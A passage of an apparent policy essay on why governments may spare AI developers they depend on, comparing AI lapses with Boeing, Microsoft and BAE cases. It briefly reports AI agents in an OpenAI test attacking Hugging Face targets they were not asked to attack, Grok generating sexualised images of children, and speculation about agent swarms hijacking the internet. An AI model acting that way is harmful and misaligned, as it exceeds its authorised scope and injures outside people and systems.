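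Wang and Gewirtz wrote their essay as a warning to Washington, and they rely on a handful of episodes in two countries. They don't claim that governments usually crush their champions, and they expect American officials and companies to reach an understanding. They also describe the damage Beijing did to itself. Alibaba has lost around two-thirds of its stock market value and venture capital funding has collapsed, though they don't separate the effects of the crackdown from those of China's wider economic troubles. If other governments read the episode as they do, they will think harder before hurting a champion, which would fit the dependence view.

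### Thin law

Some leniency may come from gaps in the law rather than from how much officials need a company. The United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier AI, so an official who wants to punish a lapse has to use a law that Congress wrote for something else.

The most flexible of these is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes customers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and the benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh that injury. If a developer told its customers that it followed its safety framework but secretly skipped the tests, the FTC could call that deception. The FTC would have a harder case against a developer that had promised nothing, so companies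 have a reason to keep their promises vague.

The Act's penalties are also weak. For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys. In the deterrence model, the expected penalty for a first offence is therefore close to zero, even if the FTC is certain to act.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has much harsher penalties, but it applies to people who break into computers intentionally. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the agents went after targets "they were not asked to attack". A person who did the same thing would be easy to charge. To charge anyone at OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to show that an employee intended a break-in, and an engineer who sets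 up a careless test does not intend one. The Act does cover reckless damage, but only where the intruder got in on purpose. A prosecutor could make the novel argument to a jury that the agents' aims count as the company's. Victims can also sue under the Act but would face the same difficulty.

The federal measures on frontier models are voluntary. In June 2026 the president ordered a scheme for the government to examine these models before release, but developers may legally decline to take part. The White House Accord, which companies signed in September, is not legally binding either. Crowell & Moring point out that its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into legislation.

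OpenAI's requests to Congress suggest which safety duties developers do not yet have, since a company would have little reason to ask for duties it already had. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a proposal that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, published on 9 September. He asked for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity requirements, rules on reporting incidents, and mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour. He also asked that developers be required to give prompt written notice when a model gets round its security controls, and to pass an alignment evaluation before releasing a model. Officials may never hear of a lapse if developers have no duty to report it, and they have no safety test on which to refuse a model if it is not evaluated before release.

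Antitrust law may even punish companies for agreeing to slow down together. Private plaintiffs have filed suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Meanwhile, no federal safety law prohibits a company from skipping its tests and racing ahead.

States have filled some of the gap. Several now require developers to publish transparency plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that officials act when they have a law to enforce. Members of Congress are considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent evaluation.

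If thin law protects developers from punishment, a start-up unknown to the military will escape as easily as OpenAI does, but if dependence protects them, the start-up will be treated more harshly. Supporters of the thin law view also expect a good statute to lead to penalties, whereas supporters of the dependence view expect officials to leave it unused whenever enforcing it would cut off a supplier they need.

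The strongest evidence against the thin law view is that officials found legal means against Anthropic when they wanted them. The Fable 5 directive came three days after the model's release and did not rest on an AI safety statute. Export control and procurement law give the executive branch broad powers to protect the state, but officials have much less legal power to act when the victims are members of the public or other companies.

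The law may also be thin because the government depends on AI developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. If lawmakers refuse to write rules because they think the country needs its developers, no enforcement agency ever has to decide whether to go easy on them, and enforcement records alone would not reveal the protection. Even the FTC, which buys little from these companies, has a tie to the AI race. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep America ahead in AI.

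### What the companies asked for in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay about limiting AI development. Only Anthropic called for binding law in its essay, though VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, treat the two as a joint plea for regulation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. InfoCom's Greek summary, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), gives the details. Developers would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. A developer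 would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary promises fail if even one company drops out. VandeHei and Allen quote him: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also wants states to be free to go further than Congress, and says complying with the new rules should not protect companies from liability for harm. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House had asked for close to the opposite on both points.

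Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote a vaguer essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* reports that the essay proposes no new law or compulsory government checks. OpenAI had already asked for binding federal rules in Lehane's September proposal, so the essay added an idea about where the limits should lie but no way to enforce them.

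That omission matters because OpenAI argues that common standards would avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If nobody enforces the standards, the cautious company is still at a disadvantage. Measuring compliance would also be hard. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores.

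David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies a rule is supposed to restrain have shaped it for their own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large developers with one family of models can absorb, and that they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an audit cost $2 million, a company worth hundreds of billions would barely notice the bill, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank would spend two-fifths of its money on it.

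Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, made a related complaint in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026). He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using alarm about cheap Chinese models to win privileges for themselves, and urged Republicans not to let them turn "patriotic language into a protection racket". Grogan supports Trump's wish to beat China but disputes the idea that this means looking after the companies that currently lead.

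*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, criticised the voluntary steps that Anthropic announced alongside its proposals. The company said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the work begin. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, although the newsletter concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

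Sacks is right about the paperwork, but his argument does not hold for the rest of the plan. The power to block a release would mostly restrain the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Small custom models could escape most of the burden if lawmakers tied the duties to a model's capabilities, as OpenAI's September proposal did. Safety advocates would resist a wide exemption, since people can download some small models and strip out their safeguards. Anthropic may profit from its proposals, but that does not make them bad law. Hygiene inspections can prevent food poisoning even if a supermarket lobbies for them to drive out a smaller competitor.

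In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's safety law, SB 53, and keeps a separate one that it treats as its real framework.

The power to block models that Amodei proposes has another difficulty, which his critics have not raised. A government that depends on a model would lose its own access by blocking it, so officials might never use the power. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making the block automatic, so that no model goes on sale until it has passed its tests. An official who wanted to be lenient would then have to sign an exemption.

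### Deliberate restraint

Officials who oppose strict AI rules cite competition with China. Homeland Security Newswire quotes Vice President JD Vance as fearing that an American pause in AI development to work on safety might leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). Senator Ted Cruz made a similar case when he called for out-innovating China. InfoCom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress.

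Vance, Cruz and Trump were talking about rules, but the argument also applies to penalties that delay a developer. A penalty cannot undo the harm from a lapse, but it can prevent future lapses. If the penalty helps a less careful Chinese developer take the lead, however, the next serious lapse may come from a company that no American official can punish. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore choose to be lenient and defend that choice in public.

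Amodei accepts part of this reasoning, although he wants much stricter rules than Trump does. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. In his September essay he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China's projects, because beyond that the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

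His limit becomes tight if the delays add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers lead by seven months and that a 60-day waiting period delays each new generation of models by two months. After three generations they have lost six months, and after four they are a month behind. With a 90-day wait, they fall behind after three. This example probably overstates the damage, because developers can do other useful work while they wait and the Chinese developers may slow down too. Amodei wants the United States to lengthen the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and protecting the developers' models from theft.

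By the same arithmetic, penalizing a single company reduces the country's lead much less. Amodei says that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose the leading one is seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and its closest American rival is five months ahead. If the government holds the leader back for six months, the leader's advantage shrinks to one month, but the country's lead falls by only two months, to five, because the rival has kept working. An official who lets a company off for the sake of the race therefore needs to show that no other American company is close behind.

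An official who holds back on principle would be equally lenient towards a developer whose models the government had never bought, and would become stricter once the country's lead in AI looked safe. An official who holds back because the government depends on the developer would still have that reason after the race ended, since the army would still be using the models. Neither official has much reason to waive an ordinary fine.

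Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, doubts that the American lead over China will ever look safe. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people kept describing China as catching up. She thinks they judge the gap by China's other strengths, many of which matter little for frontier models.

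One of these is talent. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips, which more power does not fix. Qian disputes the idea that China also has a great store of data, arguing that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same Western internet. Progress also comes increasingly from a later stage of training that needs specialised data, some of which Chinese laboratories still buy.

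She concludes that unless people face this anxiety, "get ahead first" will always be available as an argument against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI. Abiri's figures from Chatbot Arena showed the American lead almost gone by February 2025, but Qian finds a persistent gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The two measures differ because people may like two chatbots' answers equally well even when one model is better at hard problems. The disagreement helps her case, because it shows that an official can find a number to support nearly any feeling about the lead.

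An official could accept all her figures and still favour restraint, because he fears what China might do with even a brief advantage and so thinks a lead of a few months is too small. But she shows that if he refuses to say how large a lead would be enough, his reason can excuse leniency for ever. He could answer her by committing in advance to a figure and a way of measuring it, such as six months on an index that both sides accept, and promising to enforce the rules whenever the lead is larger.

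Restraint also assumes that a lapse at home would do less harm than losing the lead. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast is speculative, and he has an interest in the policy it supports, but a disaster of that size would probably shrink the United States' lead more than a penalty would. The argument for restraint is much stronger for small lapses, but these seldom call for a sanction that would slow a company down.

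### What would tell these views apart

Any of the three explanations could account for the same lenient decisions, so a list of those decisions cannot show which one is right. The explanations differ more on which companies escape punishment, what leads to a heavy sanction, and what a strong safety law would change.

| View | Who gets off lightly | What brings a heavy sanction | What a strong safety law would change |
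|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Firms the government could not soon replace | A serious lapse by a firm with a ready substitute | More fines, but few contracts cancelled or releases blocked |
| State control | Firms that do as officials ask | Defiance | Officials gain another way to press firms that resist |
| Thin law | Any firm whose lapse no law covers | Conduct that an existing law clearly forbids | Penalties follow lapses much more often |
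| Deliberate restraint | All domestic developers, while the lead looks small | Conduct that helps the rival | Little, until officials think the lead is safe |

Older industries are the clearest test of whether governments punish companies less when they depend on them. Governments have relied on banks, aircraft makers and arms contractors for decades, and have had detailed laws for punishing these companies. If officials were lenient with suppliers they could not replace despite these laws, a lack of rules cannot fully explain what happens in AI. If they punished essential and replaceable suppliers alike, the dependence view loses much of its support.

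For AI, the relevant evidence is which authorities punished developers after real safety lapses, and for what. A state attorney general and a Pentagon buyer may have different powers to punish the same failure and different amounts to lose by doing so. If only the authorities with strong laws act, whether or not they need the company, that favours the thin law view. Dependence is the favoured explanation if several authorities have the power to act but only those that don't need the company use it.

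The November 2026 elections may also lead to a test of the fourth column. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and The Business Times reports that their victories, along with public worry about AI, have made a safety law more likely. Trump could still veto one, and if he cited China as his reason, AI law would stay thin because of deliberate restraint.

The reason a champion is punished also matters. If the heaviest sanctions fall on companies that criticise officials or refuse their requests, while companies whose models harm outsiders receive only letters, then the state-control and dependence views could both be correct, each for a different kind of offence. Developers would then have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government and much less reason to spend money on safety.

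## How other essential suppliers were punished

The longest record of how a government treats suppliers it needs comes from cases of fraud against the Pentagon. The government is the victim in these cases, so officials have more reason to be severe than when a chatbot offends other people. If they went easy on essential suppliers that cheated them, they would probably go at least as easy on suppliers whose mistakes hurt somebody else.

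### Fraud against the Pentagon

*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) studied how investors reacted to press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions among military contractors. The sample covered 98 companies, 249 alleged frauds and 396 press reports from 1983 to 1995, according to *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), a thesis by two Air Force investigators.

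Karpoff and his co-authors measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share price's actual movement and the movement expected from the market as a whole. If the market rises 1% on the day a newspaper reports a fraud, and a contractor whose shares usually move with the market falls 3%, its abnormal return is minus 4%, or a loss of $20 million for a company worth $500 million. This measure catches penalties that a list of fines would miss, because officials seldom announce that they have become less willing to buy from a supplier, but investors who suspect it will sell their shares. Investors can guess wrong, so the researchers also looked at what the companies later earned from the government.

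After the news, contractors outside the Pentagon's top 100 lost market value and then government revenue. These losses were related to how much of their income came from government contracts. For the top 100, the changes in share value and government revenue were negligible.

The shares of the top 100 contractors still fell significantly less when Karpoff and colleagues controlled for company size, the characteristics of each fraud and repeat offences. Without these controls, the difference might be explained by large companies' ability to absorb fines that would cripple small ones, or by the large contractors having committed milder frauds or had cleaner records.

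The study tested three ideas about these penalties. The first is that they are too light for every supplier, and the second is that they deter fraud well and may even be too harsh. The third, the influential contractor hypothesis, is that the government punishes minor suppliers heavily and spares the ones it needs. The results fit the third idea best. Minor and essential suppliers were subject to the same fraud law, so a lack of law cannot explain the difference in their punishment.

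The study is weaker on why the top 100 were punished lightly. The ranking reflects how much a company sells to the Pentagon, not how hard it would be to replace. A company can sell the army a lot of boots and still have a dozen competitors. Large contractors also have lobbyists and factories in many congressional districts, so political influence could explain the leniency even if the government didn't fear losing supply. AI developers would be a better test of the two explanations than arms makers, because the four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, while Lockheed Martin won $40.6 billion from the Pentagon in 2018. If the government is lenient with a small seller whose product is hard to replace, sales volume cannot be the reason.

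Penalties have been small relative to the contractors' government business. McLaughlin and Rowe counted 332 fraud cases since 1995 among the ten largest defence contractors, which paid $7.4 billion in penalties. Those penalties equal 4.8% of the $154.8 billion the contractors won in 2018 alone, or about 0.2% a year when spread over the whole period. Their thesis also reports that fines had almost no effect on later fraud, but this finding deserves little weight because the fraud rates in the thesis conflict. The text gives 213 company-years with fraud out of 1,021, or 21%, while the summary table gives an average of 78%. The two would nearly agree if someone had swapped the codes for fraud and no fraud.

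*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) used 296 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 2000 and 2012, and followed the accused companies' contracts over the four years around each filing. It used lawsuits because newspapers tend to report the frauds that make good stories, which may distort studies that rely on them. Agencies did not reduce their total spending with an accused company, but they replaced about 14% of its cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, which gave it less opportunity to cheat. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs plus a profit, so if a $100 million job ends up costing $120 million, the government pays the extra $20 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays it.

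Continuing to buy at that stage may be fair, because the government eventually declines to prosecute most of these cases. When an investigation ended in a settlement, agencies cut the value of the company's contracts by about 15%. That is an average over all accused companies, so it could combine a large cut for the replaceable ones with no cut for the rest.

### Bans with exceptions

Agencies can also refuse to deal with a dishonest company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, a suspended company generally cannot win new federal contracts while an investigation or lawsuit lasts, and a debarred one cannot win them for a fixed period. McLaughlin and Rowe put the usual maximum for debarment at three years. Because the bar mainly applies to new contracts, a suspension leaves much of existing supply in place.

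The Department of Defense (2011) argued that suspension and debarment should stay discretionary so that officials can act early, without waiting for a conviction. This is a good argument, since an automatic ban would need proof, which takes years. But the same discretion lets officials spare a company they need. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, testified that the government had not suspended or debarred a single major contractor in the decade before her group's report on the subject.

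Some of the bans on large companies did little damage. In 1989 the government debarred Boeing's Washington office for mishandling Pentagon planning documents, but that office supplied no goods or services. In the 1980s the government suspended General Dynamics, then awarded the company new contracts worth $892.2 million on the day the suspension ended. McLaughlin and Rowe cite both as penalties that were more symbolic than effective.

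A later suspension of Boeing was more substantial. In July 2003 the Air Force announced that the company had thousands of pages of its rival Lockheed Martin's documents, and suspended three of its business units. According to POGO's *Suspension and debarment*, the government granted three waivers during the suspension that let Boeing take rocket launch contracts worth more than $100 million. Officials told POGO off the record that they had granted two of these because starting again would cost taxpayers money and take years. The dependence view predicts such exemptions for critical uses, and for the reason the officials gave. Apart from the waivers, the three units remained shut out of new government work.

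### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that it had deceived regulators about a system linked to the crashes. On the same day, the department agreed to drop the charge later if Boeing met the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing paid a $243.6 million fine and promised to build a fraud prevention programme.

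In January 2024, two days before prosecutors were due to drop the charge, a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found lax controls in Boeing's factories. In May, the Justice Department declared Boeing in breach of the agreement for failing to design, implement and enforce its compliance programme, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

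Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. According to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025), the terms included a fine, at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, and an independent monitor, an outsider who works inside the company to check that it keeps its promises. In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

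By then, Fortune (2025) noted, Trump's return to office was about to bring new leadership to the Justice Department. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing, under which it would ask the court to dismiss the charge. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) put the settlement at $1.1 billion, including fines and compensation for the victims' families. A compliance consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the monitor.

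O'Connor criticized this deal in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He recalled that prosecutors had told him Boeing could not fix its own culture, yet they now proposed to let Boeing fix it with a consultant it had picked. He called their claim that they might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the charge. He nevertheless granted the dismissal in November 2025, because the law required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith and did not let him substitute his judgment for theirs. In 2026 an appeals court refused to intervene, holding that it had no jurisdiction under the victims' rights law to review the substance of the dismissal.

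The dependence view explains some of this. Debarment often follows a conviction, and Boeing had won $29.8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2018, so the government had an obvious interest in avoiding a conviction. The strongest critic of the deal was a judge, whose court does not depend on Boeing as a supplier. But none of the prosecutors' reasons that O'Connor recorded concerns Boeing's value as a supplier. The prosecutors cited compensation for the families, a fine at the legal maximum, progress in Boeing's compliance programme and an end to a difficult case. Some of the families supported the agreement.

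Boeing's case is a bigger problem for the dependence view. In 2024 the Justice Department declared a breach and got Boeing to agree to plead guilty, but a year later it dropped the charge. The country needed Boeing as much in 2025 as in 2024, so dependence cannot explain the difference. A change of leadership is a better explanation, whatever the new leaders' motives were.

The case also shows how a deferred penalty can become a weaker deterrent. Relatives who opposed the 2025 agreement argued that the time limit on the charge had expired, so prosecutors could not bring it again even if Boeing broke its promises a second time. If they are right, Boeing has much less reason to keep this agreement than it had to keep the 2021 one.

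### Microsoft after the 2023 email hack

Boeing's failures killed airline passengers, while Microsoft's exposed the email of American officials who deal with China. The government was therefore a direct victim of Microsoft's failures when it decided how to respond.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major hacks, describes how hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts in May 2023. They used a stolen signing key, the secret that Microsoft uses to stamp the digital passes that let people into their accounts. When the review was published, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts,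 but a second flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers enter almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the hack, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid for a premium licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alarm based on them. Microsoft later published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

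The board concluded that the hack "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It noted that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also said that Microsoft must meet the highest standards because its products support national security. But the board could only make recommendations, so it imposed no fine and appointed no monitor. Its main recommendations to Microsoft were that the chief executive should publish a reform plan with deadlines, and that the company's leaders should consider putting security ahead of new features until they had made substantial improvements.

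Microsoft cooperated fully with the review and had already started a security programme. Its president, Brad Smith, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security. Its federal business continued. In May, Schmitt and Wyden (2024), a Republican and a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about a plan to buy more from the company. They accused the Pentagon of "doubling down" on a failed strategy and asked whether it had considered other vendors, according to Axios' *Senators express "serious concern" with Pentagon's Microsoft plan* (2024). The Pentagon said it would keep using Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *Despite hack and senate complaints, Pentagon says it will continue Microsoft usage*.

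Later that year FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services before agencies use them, had a chance to reject GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. ProPublica found that reviewers complained of a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had not supplied proper documentation. FedRAMP approved the product anyway, with what ProPublica called a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies. The approval helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars, according to the passage reproduced in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026).

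The reviewers approved GCC High because agencies across the government were already using it, according to Slashdot's summary of ProPublica's investigation, *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*. They did so even though they had written down their doubts and had the power to refuse. This is the best single piece of evidence for the dependence view in the older record. Thin law can explain why nobody fined Microsoft after the 2023 hack, but not why the reviewers approved the product. Refusal would have forced agencies to move sensitive data to another system, which carries its own risks.

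Government buyers also have trouble detecting such problems. ProPublica pointed out that FedRAMP relies partly on outside assessors whom the cloud company hires and pays, so they have a reason not to look too hard.

Officials reacted much faster in July 2025, when ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. Within three days, Microsoft had said it would stop using those engineers for the military and Hegseth had ordered a review, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter to Hegseth from Senator Jeanne Shaheen. Microsoft could fix the problem without interrupting its service, which probably made it easier for officials to insist on the change.

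### BAE Systems and the Saudi inquiry

Officials rarely admit to sparing a company punishment in the national interest, but the British government came close in the case of BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, began investigating whether BAE had paid bribes in connection with the Al-Yamamah deals, under which Britain had sold Saudi Arabia military aircraft since the 1980s. BAE's lawyers asked the attorney general to halt the inquiry, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and could lose Britain a huge export order, but the SFO continued.

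In 2006, as investigators were about to gain access to Swiss bank records, Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism and break off talks about buying Typhoon fighters. That December, Robert Wardle, the director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), ended the Saudi inquiry. The government said the decision was based on national and international security, and that officials had given no weight to commercial interests or the national economic interest.

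The wording mattered because of Article 5 of the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Article 5 lets each country investigate foreign bribery under its own rules, but its investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", the potential effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. A government that has signed the convention is not allowed to spare a bribing company because it is a national champion.

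Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, took the decision to court. In April 2008 the High Court held that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously overturned that ruling. The judges accepted that Wardle could weigh the danger to British lives. They did not settle whether he had complied with Article 5, because he had said he would have made the same decision even if it broke the treaty.

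Britain feared losing Saudi intelligence more than it feared losing BAE, so the case only partly shows a national champion being protected. But it exposes a weakness in Article 5, which does not mention national security. A minister whose decision saves both a fighter contract and an intelligence partnership can say it was made only for the partnership. An official who wanted to spare an AI developer could cite security even more easily, because American officials already describe the race with China as a matter of national security. A version of Article 5 for AI would have to rule out security as a reason too, and few governments would give up the right to consider it. A more modest rule could require officials to publish their reasons whenever they drop a case against a supplier, and to have someone outside the government check any security claim in private.

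BAE still received some punishment. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy charges that included making false statements about its anti-corruption programme. It paid a $400 million fine and accepted an independent monitor for three years. In Britain it admitted to poor record-keeping over a sale to Tanzania, in a settlement worth £30 million. It continued to do business in the United States, and McLaughlin and Rowe list $6.9 billion in Pentagon contracts for BAE in 2018.

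### Sanctions that leave supply intact

In these cases, officials punished suppliers in several ways while continuing to use their products. Some punishments hurt the firms much more than others.

| Sanction | Example | What it took from the firm | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | BAE in 2010, $400 million | Money | All supply |
| Independent monitor | BAE in 2010 | Privacy and some control | All supply |
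| Worse contract terms | Companies that whistleblowers accused | Protection against cost overruns | All supply |
| Fewer orders | Companies that settled fraud cases | About 15% of contract value | Most supply |
| Suspension with waivers | Boeing in 2003 | New work, apart from the waivers | Rocket launches |
| Approval with a warning | Microsoft's GCC High | Some reputation | All supply |

An independent monitor can do more than a fine, because he makes the government more likely to hear about the next offence. A consultant the company picks has a reason to keep it happy, as do the assessors whom cloud companies pay. Boeing would have had less influence over the choice of monitor if Judge O'Connor had been able to make it himself, though a judge may know little about aircraft factories.

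The approval with a warning barely counts as a sanction. It moved the risk from Microsoft to the agencies, which had to decide whether to trust a product that government reviewers could not vouch for.

Schmitt and Wyden wanted the Pentagon to consider buying from more vendors instead. Having a second supplier makes the other punishments easier to use, though they can still harm the government. *Antitrust Enforcement*, by Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues, examines American government procurement after the Justice Department brought antitrust cases against contractors. Other companies, particularly small ones, gained market share, partly because the government temporarily excluded the defendants. But contract performance in those markets got worse, mainly on complex projects. A government that drops a supplier of complex work should therefore expect poorer results for a while, even when competitors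 are willing to take over.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Replacing an AI model takes less time than replacing a rocket. The officials who granted Boeing's waivers said replacing its rockets would take years, while the Pentagon took most of a year to move its classified work off Claude. For that reason alone, an AI developer should expect less leniency than Boeing received. But Microsoft may be the better comparison, because its product had spread through ordinary government work, as AI models are now doing. If an agency builds its forms, databases and training around one model, replacing that model could become as hard as replacing its email system, even when a rival is just as good.

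Punishments designed for arms makers are also the wrong length for AI. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, a three-year debarment would cover six generations. Officials would see that as close to permanent exclusion and would probably waive it or never impose it. A three-month ban would be more believable, but the developer might lose very little if no contract came up for renewal in that time. The Pentagon's July 2025 AI contracts run for two years, so even a one-year suspension from new contracts could begin and end before any of them needed renewing.

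Rapid change also makes it harder to keep a second supplier ready. An aircraft that passes its tests remains a usable substitute for years, but an AI model that matched the leader in spring may be well behind by autumn, and officials must test each new version before relying on it. But the leader can lose its advantage just as quickly, so an official who is afraid to punish the best developer today may soon find a better one.

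A monitor at an AI developer would need to review each new model before release, whereas Boeing's would have checked one compliance programme over several years. Finding no problems in one model would reveal little about the next. Developers would resist these reviews more than a fine, because the reviews would slow them down and let an outsider see their most valuable secrets.

The Cyber Safety Review Board advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until it had fixed its security, while customers kept using what they already had. A similar sanction may suit AI better than any of those above. After a serious lapse, a government could block a developer's next model and keep using the current one. The army would lose only the improvement, while the developer would lose ground to its rivals each month. An official who thinks the AI race matters might still hesitate, but he would give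 up much less by blocking a new model than by switching off one that people were using.

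## What followed the American safety lapses of 2025 and 2026

Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, models from American developers generated sexual images of children, broke into other organisations' computers and sent unwanted visa applications to the State Department. By early December 2026, no American authority appears to have fined a developer or cancelled a contract over these failures, but officials had responded. California and other states had sued OpenAI, and the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

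### The lapses and who they harmed

The earliest cases involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. It promoted Nazi ideology in the summer of 2025, and on 14 July the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI. A far more harmful episode followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of X, Musk's social network, could have Grok alter photos of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Reuters found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026).

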